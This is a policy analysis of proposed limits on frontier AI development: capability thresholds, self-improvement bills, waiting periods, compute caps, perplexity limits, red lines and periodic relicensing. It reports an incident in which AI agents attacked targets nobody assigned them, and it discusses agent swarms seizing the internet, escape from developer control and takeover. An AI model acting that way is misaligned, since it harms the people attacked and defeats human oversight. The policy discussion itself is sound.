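The EU's fixed number is based on a similar relative definition. The Act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission says this capability level is not fixed and expects it to rise. When a provider disputes its model's status, the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. The Commission could therefore treat two equally capable models differently if their providers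 notified it two years apart.

### Bills on self-improving AI

Both kinds of threshold can miss a company that uses AI to speed up its own research. The July text of the FRONTIER Act includes help with weapons, cyberattacks without human oversight and escape from the developer's control in its definition of catastrophic risk, but it has no separate category for recursive self-improvement.

*'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Representative Ro Khanna was planning a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties. Such a ban would need a definition of self-improvement. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asked whether the ban would cover a coding agent that improves the software used for training, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Anthropic's Claude already writes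 most of the company's product code, so the definition would determine whether the ban stopped ordinary work or only forms of self-improvement that have not happened yet.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned in June that a proposed federal framework relied on metrics for recursive self-improvement that did not yet exist. A more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would first have the National Institute of Standards and Technology track these abilities, according to the Office of Congressman Whitesides.

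*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader proposals that Congress had by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, and Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement.

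Under the SAFE draft, the regulator could limit how fast a company's models gain capability, or limit the inputs to their development. It could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. A limit on the rate of improvement avoids Lorica's question because it applies whether the gains come from coding agents, new staff or more chips. But the regulator would still have to choose a measure of capability and decide when human oversight was no longer "meaningful".

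Most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. At its average 2026 pace, OpenAI would release 15 or 16 flagship models in those 18 months.

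## Speed limits, waiting periods and red lines

A capability threshold requires somebody to decide whether a particular model has crossed it. Some proposed rules try to avoid that decision. A government could limit how fast AI improves across all models, permanently ban certain outcomes, or require companies to get new permission at set dates in order to continue. Each rule raises the questions of whether it needs a measure of capability, whether it stops total capability from growing, and who can change it.

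### Amodei's case for pacing

Pacing means choosing how fast AI develops, without necessarily stopping it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

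Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly, so slowing down to study their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are far more informative. Amodei believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if they gained an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities and spent it on alignment.

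A sceptic could answer that the next models will be even more informative, so there will always be a reason to go a little further before slowing down. Amodei's argument avoids this objection only if current models already show the faults that matter most, and the Hugging Face incident is evidence that they show some of them.

### A waiting period for new models

Amodei gave figures on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a possible law. One of its five principles was a speed limit to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human intervention or understanding. AI already helps with mundane parts of AI research, such as writing code to filter data, so Amodei wanted a principled line between that kind of help and full self-improvement.

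In a passage that Lifland (2026) reprints in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he suggested a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make later models more capable. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

Anthropic adopted a shorter version as an experiment. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for capabilities research. It also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

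One advantage of the waiting period is that it holds researchers back more when progress is faster, without anyone having to amend the rule. If capability rises by *v* points a year and the wait is *w* years, the model that researchers may use is about *v* × *w* points behind the newest one. A 90-day wait therefore keeps them about 3.5 points behind when capability rises by 14 points a year, and about 7 points behind when it rises by 28.

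But the proposed law would still require measuring capability, because it covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities. If the agency compared each model with its predecessor, a company could escape the rule by improving its models in small steps. As with altered medical devices, the agency would do better to compare each model with the last one that had to wait.

### How much time the measures would buy

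Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and has modelled several of these measures. The estimates are medians from wide ranges.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
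| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | The "intelligence explosion" | About a year |

The six-week delay achieves so little in the model because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later training stages anyway, which outsiders cannot determine. Another reader pointed out that a public promise would make cheating riskier, since an employee could expose it.

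The estimates for the longer wait are generous because they assume it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. If a company could avoid the wait by making only small improvements, the delay would be shorter.

The 15% figure for the cap comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). The cap limits an input, so enforcing it does not require measuring capability, but somebody has to classify each computing job as capabilities research or something else. Larsen and Dean admit there are many edge cases. They also think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

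The mathematician Olle Häggström made a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). If AI passes beyond human control after six more generations of Claude, and all progress stops during each 14-day wait, the waits gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. He called this assumption optimistic. Under the same assumption, waits of 60 to 90 days would gain 360 to 540 days, close to the low end of the "year or two" that Amodei wants. The AI Futures Project's estimates are much lower because companies would keep doing research with their older models while each new one waited.

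### A speed limit without an end point

If the best model scores *C* today and models become dangerous at a score of *D*, then at a maximum speed of *v* points a year they become dangerous after

(*D* − *C*) / *v* years

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026 was 174. Suppose, for illustration, that the danger starts at 244. Models would reach that score in 5 years if they gained 14 points a year, and in 10 years if they gained 7. At any steady rate above zero, they would eventually reach it. A waiting period is even less restrictive than a speed limit, because it makes research harder but sets no maximum speed.

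A limit on risk per month has the same flaw. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a rule that companies must keep existential risk below 1% a month. If the risk stayed just under that limit, it would add up to about 11% in a year (1 − 0.99¹²) and about 45% in five years. To limit the total, a regulator would have to lower the monthly figure over time.

Supporters can reply that safety research needs time, but estimates of how much differ. Suppose dangerous models are two years away at full speed. If solving alignment takes four years, halving the speed is enough. If it takes twenty, progress has to be ten times slower, which for companies would be almost the same as stopping. Amodei hopes that a year or two will make a large difference, while Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years.

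The time gained from a speed limit also has to be used. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, lists three things that safety depends on: progress in safety research, the ability to judge risk, and the ability to restrain development. A speed limit does not automatically produce the first two.

An economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) suggests that giving safety research more computing power may matter more than delaying capabilities. Slowing capability research gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each new ability, but it also exposes society to the dangers of each level for longer. In one scenario, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early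 on, reduces this to 51% without delaying any capability. Among the rules Gan tested, also cutting capability research lowered the risk by at most about one more percentage point. These results depend heavily on the assumed figures, but they count against treating delay as a benefit in itself.

### Slowing down or stopping

Amodei rejects a full stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes developers can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. The promise does not specify what evidence would change the company's mind, so the company would decide whether the condition had been met.

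One reader commenting on the LessWrong post gives the strategic argument for this position. If the outcome has an 80% chance of being good when Anthropic leads and a 60% chance when a less careful company does, Anthropic would make things worse by stopping alone. The argument is valid on those figures, but it depends on the assumptions that somebody will build the technology anyway and that Anthropic is that much safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the second assumption because he considers even the best current safety practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

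Häggström rejects the strategy altogether. He had compared AI developers to a driver in thick fog who knows the Grand Canyon is somewhere nearby. Slowing from 90 km/h to 50 is not enough, he wrote, and the driver has to stop the car. After reading the November essay, he thought 85 km/h described Amodei's offer more fairly than 50. He also believes that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do.

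A driver in fog doesn't know where the edge is, but Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that even a driver who can see it should not wait until the last moment to brake, because the brakes may work less well than expected. Westover therefore objects to letting companies continue until auditors find a particular model unsafe. Other countries, Westover adds, are more likely to believe a company or government that gives something up by slowing down now than one that promises to stop later.

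The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. A pause would allow more time and show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If China refused and kept racing, Lifland would have US companies resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. The pause would end if talks failed, although negotiators might disagree about when that had happened.

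The main practical objection to any slowdown is that the United States could lose to China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that this advantage matters more than a few months' lead in research. Parrack also considers how the advantage could weaken, for example if export controls on chips failed.

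### Who could move the limit

Anthropic can end its 14-day experiment whenever it likes. Under Amodei's proposed law, a government agency would control the waiting period, and Amodei describes only the agency's power to lengthen it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf questioned whether the AI industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he also criticised Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties, and METR cannot.

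Even a regulator that could impose penalties would need to know when a company was cheating. A company could run a new model on hidden chips during the waiting period and use the results in its research. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors cannot verify that a company is delaying internal use unless they also track where its computing power goes.

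### Freezing at a fixed level

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes two restrictions on the models companies may use for AI research. A "lag" permits only models of at least a certain age, so the permitted capability level can rise as newer models reach that age. A "freeze" prohibits using models above a fixed capability level.

Westover suggests either a six-month wait before a new model can be used or a ban on using models made after January 2026. In January 2030, the wait would permit any model made before July 2029, while the ban would still permit only those from January 2026 or earlier. Because the ban depends on a date, regulators wouldn't need to measure capability, but they would have to decide whether an old model with new training counts as a new one. People could also keep building better models with the old tools, so the ban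 would slow the growth in total capability without stopping it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit on the models themselves. Developers would agree not to go beyond certain levels, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*th of *N* actual tokens, then

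perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower perplexity. A limit on perplexity would stop it from falling any further for as long as developers kept to the limit.

Models can still become more capable without improvements in pretraining. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, from which perplexity is calculated, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning produced much of the difference. Anthropic has warned that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

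A company could also manipulate the figure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. They support the limit as one measure among several, but prefer other ways of pacing.

### Red lines

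A red line is something that nobody may do, however gradually they approach it. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree internationally on red lines by the end of 2026. The call left governments to choose them, but its organisers gave examples, including letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, deploying AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction, and building AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation.

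The nuclear example is much more precise than "dangerous capability". It prohibits a government decision, so inspectors would check who has the authority to launch and would not have to test how capable the AI is. The other two depend on what a model can do and have the same borderline cases as the companies' thresholds. A chemistry textbook also helps people develop weapons, and "significantly" leaves open how much self-improvement is too much.

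Governments can also approach a sharp line in small steps. An officer might at first have an hour to review an AI system's advice to launch, then ten minutes, then thirty seconds. A human would still formally make the decision, but in thirty seconds the officer could do little more than approve the advice. A treaty could reduce this problem by also setting a minimum time for review.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. The statement described superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI, but "significantly" and "essentially all" are vague.

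The main difficulty with the ban on superintelligence is that companies can approach superintelligence in small steps. Any company can truthfully say that its next model will not be superintelligent, and if the ban applies only to the model that finally qualifies, it takes effect just one step before the disaster it is meant to prevent. The ban would have to cover work that leads towards superintelligence, so regulators would need a lower threshold based on computing power, capability or research methods.

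The conditions for lifting the ban are vague too, since the statement does not specify how many scientists make a consensus. But this vagueness favours caution, because the ban stays in place if people cannot agree on whether there is a consensus.

Red lines could stop the total from growing, at least in the prohibited direction, if governments enforced them. But neither declaration has legal force, and the governments that wrote a treaty could also amend or leave it.

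### Fresh permission on set dates

Under a calendar rule, permission to develop or sell frontier models would expire on a fixed date, and continuing would require a new decision even if the latest model was hardly better than the one before. France regulates its nuclear reactors somewhat like this. Each reactor has a full safety review every ten years, after which the regulator sets the conditions for further operation.

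No one prominent in AI policy seems to advocate this kind of rule. The best-known pacing proposals rely on computing power, waiting periods or safety tests. Companies issue risk reports on a schedule, but a company is still allowed to continue if its report is unconvincing. The monthly risk limit that Lifland and colleagues describe comes closer, since it would require an assessment every month.

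A date has no borderline cases, so if reviews are scheduled by date, nobody needs to measure capability to know when one is due. The reviewers would still need a measure of capability to reach a decision, and they would have to judge the total risk or measure it from a fixed baseline.

The interval between reviews is another problem. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) doubts that regular reports can provide continuous oversight, and asks what might go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027. At the industry's pace in early 2026, about 11 flagship models would appear between quarterly reviews and about 45 between annual ones. An emergency trigger could bring a review forward, but somebody would have to decide which model was alarming enough to set it off.

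The effect of a calendar rule also depends on what happens when the reviewers cannot agree. If permission continues by default, companies benefit from every delay and ambiguous test. If it expires by default, companies have to make a convincing case at each review, and nobody has to identify a particular model that justifies placing the burden of proof on them. Legislators could still weaken the rule by extending the deadline, as they often do with temporary laws, but they would have to do so openly and on a known date.
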